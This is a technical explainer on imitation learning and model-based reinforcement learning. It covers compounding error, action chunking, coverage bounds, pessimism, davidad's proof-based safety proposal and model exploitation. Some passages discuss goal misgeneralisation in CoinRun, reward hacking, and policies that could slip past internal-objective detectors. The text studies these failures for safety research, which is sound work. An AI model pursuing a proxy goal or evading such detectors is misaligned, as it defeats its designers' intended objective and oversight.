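The argument about p requires the policy to reproduce the expert's actions exactly, with high probability. This is reasonable when the policy chooses among four moves in a grid. But a steering angle is a real number, so a policy can come very close to the expert's angle at every step and still never match it. In a simple example from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), a learner given n exact samples of a smooth curve can get within about 1/n of the curve, yet its probability of matching the curve exactly elsewhere is zero.

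The outcome then depends on whether small differences stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the expert's control. Even for such systems, they constructed problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic cloned policy grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130.

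The construction uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well must destabilise one of the systems, where its small errors compound.

A learner that knew the true dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable and so avoid the problem, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation. A model trained only on the same demonstrations would not be enough, because the demonstrations are consistent with both systems. It would need data on what happens when the robot departs from the expert's behaviour.

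Simchowitz and colleagues found other ways around their result. Simple cloning succeeds if the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path. More complex policies can also escape this particular construction, for example by committing to several actions at once or by varying their randomness from state to state. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studied two of these remedies, committing to several actions at once and collecting more varied data.

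Another approach is to round each action to one of a finite set of values, as many vision-language-action policies do. Exact matches are then possible again, but more demonstrations don't remove the rounding error. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and nearby states give nearly the same action probabilities. They also show that adding a learned model of the dynamics improves the bound and removes the second condition.

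The assumptions behind these results lead to very different worst cases:

| Assumptions | Growth of the worst-case shortfall with H |
|---|---|
| Only the error rate on the expert's states is small | Quadratic |
| Logarithmic loss, discrete actions, deterministic expert among the candidates, one network for all steps, capped total reward | None |
| As above, but with a reward at every step | Linear |
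| As above, with a reward at every step and a separate policy for each step | Quadratic |
| One network and a reward at every step, but an expert that randomises | Linear, but it shrinks only as 1/√n, so the demonstrations needed grow as H² |
| Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, smooth deterministic policy | Exponential, up to a ceiling |
| Continuous actions rounded to fixed values, stable dynamics, smoothly varying action probabilities | Polynomial |

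Continuous actions do not always cause trouble, since the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested had them too. Most current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out some or all of it before taking a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the common explanation that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound.

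That explanation now looks doubtful. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested it on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They compared chunking with a policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. This delayed policy did as well or better. They conclude that chunking does reduce compounding error, but that acting on older observations is often enough to get the same benefit. A delay also suits the data, because the demonstrated actions were easiest to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier.

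*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how errors develop after they enter a chunked policy. Errors often grew, and few states could confidently be classed as stable. Growth was fastest at first and then levelled off, so a single exponential rate does not describe a whole run. The paper recommends explicitly training policies to recover from errors, since ordinary imitation does not reliably teach recovery.

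### Policies that learn from their own runs

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this mismatch because the policy learns from the states it reaches itself. Those states change as the policy improves. In a video game, an early policy dies quickly and gathers data mostly from the start of each level, while a better one reaches the rest. If the method discards old runs, as on-policy methods do, situations that only a poor policy gets into gradually disappear from the data.

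A policy that learns from its own runs can still fail when a feature of the environment that never varied in training changes. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

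In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent remains capable in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the data were consistent with either goal.

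Two components of an agent can generalise differently even when they are trained on the same runs, as this agent's policy and value function did. Across 950 images, the value function's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 cases.

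An agent can fail in this way and still collect the coin in many levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect that the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The study also reports that another agent, which kept learning on the new levels without seeing rewards there, did go back for the coin.

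More varied training levels also help. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find it anywhere in a level.

But such levels may be too rare to affect training. Suppose one level in 10,000 has a moved coin and the agent misses it in 41% of them, roughly the failure rate of the standard agent above. Ignoring the coin then lowers the agent's average reward by only about 0.004%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimise its largest expected regret instead. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward, so a level where the agent misses the coin has high regret however rare it is. The paper proves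 that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest expected regret.

### Would a separate model have found the coin?

The CoinRun agent had no separate world model, so the experiment does not show that one would have succeeded where the policy failed. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the dynamics and the reward, but skilful jumping does not prove that a network can predict the result of an arbitrary action. The network may have learned only which button to press near each obstacle.

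A separate model could probably have predicted most of the movement in the altered levels, since moving the coin does not change how the agent runs or falls, but it would have had no example of touching a coin in the middle of a level. More importantly, a planner that learned to score outcomes from the original levels would have faced the same ambiguity between the coin and the end wall. A programmer could program it to seek the coin, but that would supply the information that the training levels lacked.

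The robot experiments by Zhang and colleagues are a similar case. When they moved objects to new positions, policies trained by imitation tended to reach for the objects' old positions. Their planner completed the task, but the vision-language model, not the world model, located the target in the camera images.

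## How guarantees for a learned model depend on the way its data was collected

A cloned policy can have a low error rate on its expert's states and still perform very badly once it leaves them. A learned model has a similar weakness. Training makes it accurate on average over the state-action pairs in its data, but the planner may choose actions that lead to pairs that are rare or absent there. How much this can hurt performance depends on how the data was collected.

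Much of the theory uses a cost at each step instead of a reward, and lets a run go on forever. To keep the total finite, it multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. If every cost is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. In general the maximum is 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of the horizon H used for cloned policies.

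### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* bounds the error in a policy's predicted total cost in terms of the model's single-step errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration.

Let T be the real dynamics and T̂ the model's. The model's error at a pair (s, a) is the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

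$$e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\left|T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\right|$$

The error e ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If the robot's move succeeds with probability 0.95 and the model predicts 0.90, then e is 0.10 and the model puts 5% of the probability on the wrong next state.

Now fix a policy π, and imagine running it in the real environment for t steps and in the model from then on. Let G_t be the expected total cost of this hybrid run. G_0 is the model's own prediction, Ĵ(π), and as t grows G_t approaches the real total, J(π). The hybrids G_t and G_{t+1} differ in a single transition, the one out of the state at step t, which comes from the model in G_t and from the environment in G_{t+1}. After it, both continue in the model, where the expected future cost from a state s′ is V̂(s′). So

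$$G_{t+1}-G_t=\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-\hat T(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\hat V(s')\right]$$

where s_t and a_t are distributed as in the real environment. V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). At worst, the model moves a share e/2 of the probability between the cheapest state and the most expensive one, so the sum inside the brackets is at most e/2 times 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the differences over all t gives the lemma:

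$$\left|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[e(s,a)\big]$$

Here d^π is the visitation distribution of π in the real environment, with step t weighted in proportion to γ^t. For γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 45. If e averages 0.001 over the pairs that the policy visits, the predicted total is off by at most 0.045, out of a possible 10. The model's errors at pairs the policy never visits do not affect this bound.

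The factor grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), for much the same reason that the worst case for cloning grows with H². There are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which an error can occur, and each error can affect about as many later steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) extends the lemma to cover errors in a learned cost function. The average cost error is multiplied by only 1/(1 − γ), because a wrong cost affects only the step where it occurs.

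For continuous states, this error measure is strict. Suppose a model predicts with certainty that the robot will stop one millimetre from where it really stops. The two distributions then have no overlap, so e takes its maximum value of 2. Dann and colleagues recommend measures that account for distance. If V̂ changes by at most L per metre, an error of x metres contributes at most Lx to the sum inside the brackets. This helps on an open floor, but it helps less at the top of a staircase, where L is very large.

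### Two coverage coefficients

A planner compares policies, so its guarantee uses the lemma twice. Let π̂ be the policy it returns and π′ any policy we would like it to match, such as the expert's. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, explain the standard argument, which amounts to splitting the difference in real cost into three parts:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi')=\big[J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi')\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big]$$

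The middle bracket compares the two policies inside the model. It is at most zero if the planner has found the model's best policy, and otherwise at most the planning error, ε_plan. The lemma bounds the outer brackets in terms of the model's average error over the state-action pairs that π̂ and π′ visit, but training controls the average error over the exploration distribution ν. The average error over the pairs that a policy π visits is at most c^π times the average error under ν, where the coverage coefficient c^π is here the largest ratio of d^π(s, a) to ν(s, a).

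Putting these together gives Theorem 3.1 of Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*:

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\epsilon$$

C is the range of the one-step cost, and ε is the average of e under ν. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound holds with equality for some problems.

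With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost range of 1, the factor γC/(1 − γ)² is 90. If the model error is 0.001, the planner is perfect and both policies' coefficients are 2, the returned policy's total cost is at most 0.18 higher than the comparison policy's. If the returned policy's coefficient is 100 instead, the bound rises to 4.59, nearly half of the largest possible total cost, which is 10. When that coefficient is about 220, the bound reaches 10 and no longer guarantees anything.

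A coefficient of 100 can plausibly arise, for example if the strip of floor behind the table makes up 0.1% of the training data and the returned policy spends 10% of its time there. If all of the model's error is in that strip, an average error of 0.001 on the training data becomes 0.1 under the returned policy. By the lemma, the policy's predicted cost can then be wrong by as much as 4.5.

Ross and Bagnell regard the comparison policy's coefficient as unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that spends its time in states that are rare in the data. An engineer can still influence the coefficient through the choice of ν. If ν comes from a good driver's runs, for example, the coefficient for that driver is 1.

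The returned policy's coefficient is harder to deal with, because nobody can calculate it when choosing ν. The policy π̂ is planned with a model trained on data from ν, so it isn't known in advance. The only safe course is to assume the largest coefficient of any policy the planner might return. Ross and Bagnell expect this worst case to occur often in practice. If the model underestimates the cost of a region that the data rarely cover, a planner that minimises predicted cost tends to favour policies that go there.

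When a method collects its data once and then plans, sampling all state-action pairs uniformly is often the safest choice. In the 10-by-10 grid, each of the 400 pairs then has probability 1/400, so no coefficient can exceed 400. A policy that drives into the west wall from its starting cell forever reaches that limit. But to guarantee an excess cost of 0.18 with both coefficients at 400, the model's average error would have to be 0.000005, or 200 times smaller than before. The limit on the coefficients grows with the number of pairs, and uniform sampling usually requires the ability to put the system in any state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot. If the data come only from running an existing policy, the returned policy can have an infinite coefficient and perform arbitrarily worse than the policy that gathered the data.

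ε is also hard to measure in practice, because each trial shows only one next state and not the probabilities of all of them, so e cannot be calculated from data. Ross and Bagnell therefore also state their results for losses that can be estimated, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum-likelihood training minimises. The average of e is at most the square root of twice this divergence. Certifying an error of 0.001 this way requires a divergence below 0.0000005.

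*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma in which the error depends on how far the policy being evaluated diverges from the one that collected the data. This divergence is also unknown until the planner has finished.

### Collecting data where the planner goes

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to collect data from the planner's own policies, as DAgger does for a cloned policy. Their algorithm starts by planning with an initial model to get a policy. In each round, it draws half of its new transitions from the exploration distribution ν and half from running the current policy in the real system. It adds these to all the earlier data, fits a new model and plans again. At the end, it returns the best policy in the sequence or picks one at random for each run.

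To see what this achieves, let ρ be the mixture from which one round draws its data, half ν and half the current policy's visitation distribution. The average error where the current policy goes, plus the average error under ν, is exactly twice the average error under ρ. Since c^{π′} is at least 1, the two errors in the earlier argument together come to at most 2c^{π′} times the average error under ρ. The result is

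$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+c^{\pi'}\cdot\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\bar\epsilon$$

where the bars denote averages over the rounds. The returned policy's coefficient has gone. With a comparison coefficient of 2 and an average error of 0.001, the bound is 0.18 wherever the returned policy goes.

The term ε̄ measures each model's error on data that include runs of the policy planned with that model, but the model was fitted before those runs took place. The error may therefore be large in early rounds, which is why the guarantee, like DAgger's, requires a no-regret learner. When a policy enters a region where the model is wrong, transitions from that region are added to the data used to fit later models.

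Training the model requires both exploration data and data from the robot's own runs. If the model wrongly predicts that the way left of the table is blocked, the planner sends the robot right every time, and the robot's own runs confirm everything the model predicts about the right-hand route. Only exploration data from the left can correct the mistake. Ross and Bagnell use equal amounts of each kind of data because a model that cannot fit everything may fit the exploration data poorly if it is only a small share of the total.

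The guarantee still requires the exploration distribution to cover a good policy and the planner to do well in every round, which can take a lot of computation. (Vemula and colleagues reduce the computation with a method that only needs the policy to choose well, according to the model, in states drawn from ν.) The real system must also survive being run under policies planned with poor models, and some model in the class has to fit the combined data. If none does, the algorithm may fail, but the training error will be high, whereas a method that collects its data only once can have a low training error and still return a bad policy.

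Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The helicopter had to hover, and then to fly a "nose-in funnel", circling with its nose pointed at the central axis. They compared the algorithm with the collect-once method for three exploration distributions: states and actions scattered around the desired path, runs of an expert controller, and runs of the same controller with noise added to its commands.

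The interactive method did better in every case and reached good performance with all three distributions. In each hovering test, the collect-once method reached good performance with only one distribution, and not always the same one. One test added a control delay that none of the linear models could represent, so the good results did not depend on a perfect model. In the hovering tests, the interactive method also eventually outperformed the expert controller. An earlier algorithm that used the expert only in the first round improved for a while and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further exploration.

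The experiment used a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and linear models that are easy to plan with. Its results support the theory's main prediction, that a method that collects data only once depends heavily on a lucky choice of exploration data. They are weaker evidence about large neural networks, for which the no-regret guarantee generally does not hold.

### Fixed data and the principle of pessimism

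Often nobody can collect more data, as with hospital records or logs from a robot that no longer exists. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses only a fixed dataset of this kind, so it cannot run the returned policy to test the model.

A learner can choose its policy by the principle of pessimism, which assumes the least favourable possibility wherever the data are inconclusive. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) first fit the most likely model, then keep every candidate model that nearly agrees with it on the data. They score each policy by its value in whichever of these models is worst for it, and return the policy with the highest score.

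The proof is short. Uehara and Sun use rewards, so let V(π) be the real value of a policy and V_low(π) its score in the worst remaining model. If the true system is among the models that were kept, V_low(π) is never above V(π). Then

$$V(\pi')-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi')-V_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi')-V_{\text{low}}(\pi')$$

The second step holds because π̂ has the highest score of all policies. The remaining term is the amount by which the method underrates the comparison policy, which is small if the data cover that policy. It does not depend on how well the data cover π̂, the returned policy. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n transitions, with a factor that depends on the comparison policy's coefficient and the number of candidate models.

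Suppose the recorded runs all pass to the left of the table. An ordinary planner may send the robot right because the model happens to predict a short, clear path there. A pessimistic planner scores each policy by the worst result predicted by any model that fits the data. Some of those models put an obstacle on the right, so every policy that goes right gets a low score and the robot goes left, even if the right-hand route is shorter. The guarantee still holds, because it only covers comparisons with policies that the data cover.

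For a single agent, it is therefore enough for the data to cover one good policy, a condition theorists call *single-policy coverage*. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is not enough when there is an opponent, because the data must then also cover what happens when either player deviates.

Pessimism and interaction remove the same coefficient but have different requirements. Ross and Bagnell's interactive method needs real runs of imperfect policies, but it does not need the true system to be among the candidate models. Uehara and Sun's pessimistic method needs no new runs, but their proof requires the true system to be a candidate. Their result is also mainly about how much data is needed, since finding the worst model for every policy can be very hard. Practical algorithms usually approximate this search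 with a penalty on uncertain predictions.

| Training data | What it guarantees for the model | What it guarantees for the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs only | Low average error on the expert's state-action pairs | Close to the expert if the returned policy stays on those pairs; otherwise nothing |
| Uniform over all pairs | Low average error over all pairs, though one pair can be far worse | A bound for every policy, but with coefficients as large as the number of pairs |
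| Exploratory, collected once | Low average error where the exploration went | Good only if the data cover both the comparison policy and the returned policy |
| Interactive, half exploratory and half from the current policy | Low average error on both halves, if some candidate model fits them | Nearly as good as any policy that the exploration covers |
| Fixed offline data, ordinary planning | Low average error on the recorded pairs | As for exploratory data collected once |
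| Fixed offline data, pessimistic planning | The true system stays among the candidates, if it was there to begin with | Nearly as good as any policy that the data cover |

The entries for the model assume enough data and a class of models that can fit them.

### When the candidates include the true system

Theorists call a problem *realisable* if they assume the true system is one of the models the learner can represent, and *agnostic* if they don't assume this. The error ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound has two parts. One part comes from having limited data and shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The other is the error of the best model the learner can represent, which is zero in the realisable case. In the agnostic case, this second error generally remains however much data there is, and the coverage coefficients multiply it.

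Realisability also changes what counts as covered. Suppose a cart moves k metres per volt at each step, plus random noise, and the learner knows everything about it except k. All the training data were recorded at one volt, and the planner is considering three. The ratio of frequencies is infinite because three volts never occurs in the data, but the learner can still predict the movement at three volts by estimating k from the data. If the estimate of k is off by 0.01, the predicted movement is off by 1 centimetre at one volt and 3 centimetres at three.

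Uehara and Sun replace the ratio of frequencies with a coefficient that captures this:

$$C^\dagger=\sup_{P'\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P^\star)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P^\star)^2\big]}$$

P* is the true system, P′ ranges over the class of candidates 𝓜, and TV, the *total variation distance*, is half of the error e. The coefficient is large only if some candidate is badly wrong where the comparison policy goes but nearly right on the data. For the cart it is at most 9, because tripling the voltage triples the error in the predicted movement. The grid model that predicts column and row separately benefits in the same way, because data from 76 pairs determine the other 324. A correct class of models can therefore extrapolate to inputs that are out of distribution by any measure of frequency.

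All this depends on the class containing the true dynamics. Suppose the cart's motor saturates at two volts, so that three volts moves it no further than two. The model still fits the data at one volt perfectly, but its prediction for three volts is 50% too large, and nothing in the data shows this. Pessimism would not help, because every candidate that fits the data makes the same wrong prediction. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm would run the cart at three volts and record the result, which would show that no value of k fits both voltages.

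In the agnostic case, a model with lower prediction error can produce a worse policy. Vemula and colleagues give an example with two candidate models, in which a single decision in state A determines whether the agent goes on to a good state or a bad one. One model is wrong only about A, and the other is right only about A. Ordinary training selects the first because it makes fewer errors, but planning with it gives the worse policy. More data of the same kind would not change the selection. Vemula and colleagues instead fit the model by comparing the values of predicted and observed next states, so that each error counts in proportion to its effect on value.

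Dann and colleagues train the model against an adversary that searches for the policy whose value the model estimates least accurately. In their continuous-control experiments, this reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

### Proving a policy good against an explicit model

In 2022 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, made a broader case for explicit models. He divided the problem of getting a desirable policy into two steps. The first is to define a scoring function under which any policy with a nearly optimal score is acceptable. The second is to find a policy with a provably small *optimality gap*, which is the difference between its score and the best possible score.

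Model-free training, which fits a policy directly to experience without a world model, can make this gap small on the training distribution. davidad argues that the gap is unbounded outside that distribution. He expects very capable policies to fail there in something close to the worst way, by competently pursuing some other objective, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. He also does not trust methods that look inside a network for signs of a wrong objective. Two policies can behave identically and have different internals, so a search for policies that the detector does not flag may find a bad policy in a form that the detector misses.

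His alternative is to prove that the policy performs well on the intended objective. A proof needs a mathematical definition of the objective, which requires an explicit model of the world in which the policy will act. Neural networks can still supply the policy, the value function and even the predictions, but the proof covers every situation the model can represent, including those the policy never encountered in training. For CoinRun, checking the agent against the game's rules and stated goal for every possible coin position would have exposed the fault before anyone tested the agent with the coin moved.

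The proof does not apply if the real world differs from the model, as it may. A policy might behave well in every situation the model generates but badly when it meets a feature that only the real world has. The out-of-distribution problem has therefore moved from the policy to the model. A learned model's error also has no guaranteed bound outside its data, unless the model class contains the true dynamics.

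davidad accepts that a kind of event with a real chance of happening, but almost none in the model, would be a weakness. He has several replies. Matching a model to reality is, in his view, a more natural problem than matching a policy to human values. And he suggests that the damage is limited: if the model and reality are 1% apart in total variation distance, this weakness could cause at most about a 1% chance of failure. He adds that he is unsure of the exact theorem.

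Whether the claim is right depends on which distributions are 1% apart. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distributions are over *whole runs* of the policy, in the model and in reality, the claim is true by definition, because failure is one such event and its probability differs by at most one percentage point.

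If the 1% refers to single steps, it is false. The simulation lemma then allows a much larger error, and Lobel and Parr work out exactly how large. They noticed that the usual proof counts fresh misplaced probability at every step, so that the total can exceed all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. If the model misplaces at most a share x of the probability at each step, the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − x)^t. With exact knowledge of the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible error in a policy's value is

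$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-x)}$$

For x = 1%, as a share of the largest possible total, this gives:

| Discount factor γ | Usual simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999%, so no guarantee | 91% |

A simple example attains the exact bound. In reality the agent stays in a good state forever, while in the model it has a 1% chance at each step of dropping into a bad state that it can never leave. If the model and reality are swapped, a policy that is provably safe in the model has a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps and will almost certainly fail eventually. Most errors do less harm because many systems recover from a disturbance, but a safety proof must show this recovery rather than assume it.

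To keep whole runs within 1%, the single-step gap has to be about 0.01% for runs of 100 steps and about one part in a hundred million for runs of a million steps. The gap must be this small in the states the deployed policy visits. A model with an average error of 1% on its training data may be entirely wrong about those states, as the returned policy's coefficient shows. Dann and colleagues consider closeness over whole runs, for every policy, infeasible in large or continuous state spaces. So davidad's claim holds for the kind of accuracy that is hardest to achieve.

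He also suggests proving the policy safe against a whole set of models. The guarantee then depends on the distance from reality to the nearest model in the set, which can be much smaller than the distance to any single best guess. This applies Uehara and Sun's pessimism to safety, and it has the same weakness, because the set has to contain a model close to reality. A larger set makes that more likely, but fewer policies are safe in all of its models.

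Other supporters of this approach point out that useful guarantees do not always require a fully accurate model, and cite cryptography and verified aircraft controllers as examples. They also propose monitoring the environment while the system runs and switching to a safe mode when the model's predictions start to fail. That can work if the monitor reacts in time and a safe mode exists. A wheeled robot in a room can usually stop safely, which a helicopter cannot do halfway through a manoeuvre.

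## How planning seeks out a model's errors, and how novelty is detected

A cloned policy leaves its training data by accident, when a mistake takes the robot somewhere new, but a planner can leave its model's training data systematically. The planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. That prediction may be the best only because the model is wrong about the plan, a problem called *model exploitation*.

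### Why the best prediction is often wrong

Suppose the robot has plenty of data on the route to the door that passes left of the table, and the model correctly predicts that route's value, 8. Another 20 routes pass through the strip behind the table, where the robot has hardly any data, and each has a real value of 5. For each of these 20 routes independently, the model predicts 5 with probability 0.8, 9 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.1. Its overestimates are as common and as large as its underestimates, so its average error is zero.

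The planner picks the left route only if the model doesn't predict 9 for any of the other 20 routes, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, the robot takes a route with a predicted value of 9 and a real value of 5. The underestimates make no difference here, because the planner would not have picked those routes anyway. An underestimate does harm only when it affects the best route.

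Searching more routes makes the result worse. With one route behind the table, the robot gets an average real value of 7.7. With 20 routes it gets 5.4, and with 100 almost exactly 5. Real errors are rarely independent, which limits the damage. If all the routes cross the same spot, an error there makes the model overrate all of them, but the probability of that error stays at 10% however many routes there are. However, a long plan crosses many spots and can return to the same one. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

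Replanning after every step only partly corrects for the model's errors. Each plan starts from the robot's true position, but the planner still searches the same wrong predictions. If the model predicts a gap in a solid wall, the robot can keep pushing against the wall until someone retrains the model on the failed attempts, as in Ross and Bagnell's interactive method.

### When a model reverses the order of two policies

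*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the real dynamics T, and let T̂ be the model. For a given reward function and a given set of policies, T and T̂ are *exploitable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

If π is the left route and π′ is an overrated route, their real values are 8 and 5, and their predicted values are 8 and 9. The definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of *reward hacking*, in which the dynamics stay the same and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

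The main theorem shows that exploitability is almost unavoidable when there are finitely many states and actions and the policy set contains an *open subset*. That is, the set includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, and every policy that differs from it only slightly. T and T̂ are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The condition holds for the set of all policies with fixed action probabilities in each state, the set of all policies within some margin of the best one, and the set of policies that put at least 99% of the probability on a single action in every state.

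The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and therefore changes smoothly with them. At any policy, one direction of change raises the real value fastest, and one raises the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises its real value and lowers its predicted value, and the policies before and after the change form the required pair. Exploitation is impossible only if the two directions agree everywhere, and the paper proves that the rankings then agree everywhere too.

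An exploitable model may do little or no harm. The two policies it ranks in the wrong order may differ in value by only a millionth, and choosing the wrong policy among those whose real value is within ε of the best loses at most ε. A model that only swaps the order of two bad routes is exploitable by this definition, but a planner using it still picks the right route. The theorem also doesn't cover planners that compare a finite list of action sequences. The paper has no general answer for finite sets, but it gives a counterexample showing that the conditions that guarantee a harmless substitute for a reward function don't guarantee one for a model.

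The paper therefore defines a graded version. T and T̂ are *ε-exploitable* if both inequalities hold by more than ε. A short argument shows when this cannot happen. Let B be the model's largest error in the value of any policy. The two margins add up to more than 2ε, but their sum consists of the model's error on π and its error on π′, so it is at most 2B. If B is no larger than ε, there is no such pair. Lobel and Parr's exact version of the simulation lemma supplies B, and solving for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) gives the longest one that is guaranteed safe:

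$$H(\epsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\epsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)^2+4\epsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states at any state-action pair. If ε is 1, the most that a single step can earn, and δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires reducing δ to 0.01%, so a horizon about nine times as long needs a model a hundred times as accurate.

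An engineer cannot use the average test error for δ, because δ is the worst error anywhere. If the model might be entirely wrong about one pair that its data never covered, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to two steps.

### Training the model against policies that look for its errors

If a search over plans finds the errors that matter, the same kind of search can find them during training. Dann and colleagues formulate this as a game between a model M̂ and a policy π, where M is the real environment and V_π is the value of π:

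$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\left|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\right|$$

Searching over all policies in each round takes a lot of computation, so a *critic* first replaces the policy. The critic is a network that learns to distinguish real next states from predicted ones, and training adjusts the model until the critic can't tell them apart. But the critic only judges transitions from the training data. The resulting guarantee therefore depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy of interest, and it is void if the data miss the states that a policy exploiting the model's errors would visit.

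To find those states, Dann and colleagues define a second task in the real environment. The dynamics stay the same, but the reward at each step is the model's error there, measured as a distance between the real and predicted distributions of next states. A policy trained on this reward goes where the model errs most, and its runs provide new training data. Let V*_err be the largest total error that any policy can collect, and let L_v be the most that the predicted future value can change per metre. Then

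$$\max_\pi\left|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\right|\le\gamma\,L_v\,V^*_{\text{err}}$$

If the model misplaces the robot by at most one centimetre per step and γ is 0.9, the discounted sum of these errors is at most 0.1 metres under any policy. If L_v is 2, every policy's predicted value is within 0.18 of its true value.

Dann and colleagues call this relation a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the policy that accumulates the most error need not be the one whose value the model estimates least accurately. They mention a television showing static, which a good model should ignore because it has no effect on reward. But a model too simple to represent the static has a large error in front of the screen, so a policy rewarded for error could keep the robot there. The method also has to run error-seeking policies in the real system, which is harmless in the controlled two-dimensional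 setting of their experiments but could damage a physical machine.

### Penalising or ending uncertain plans

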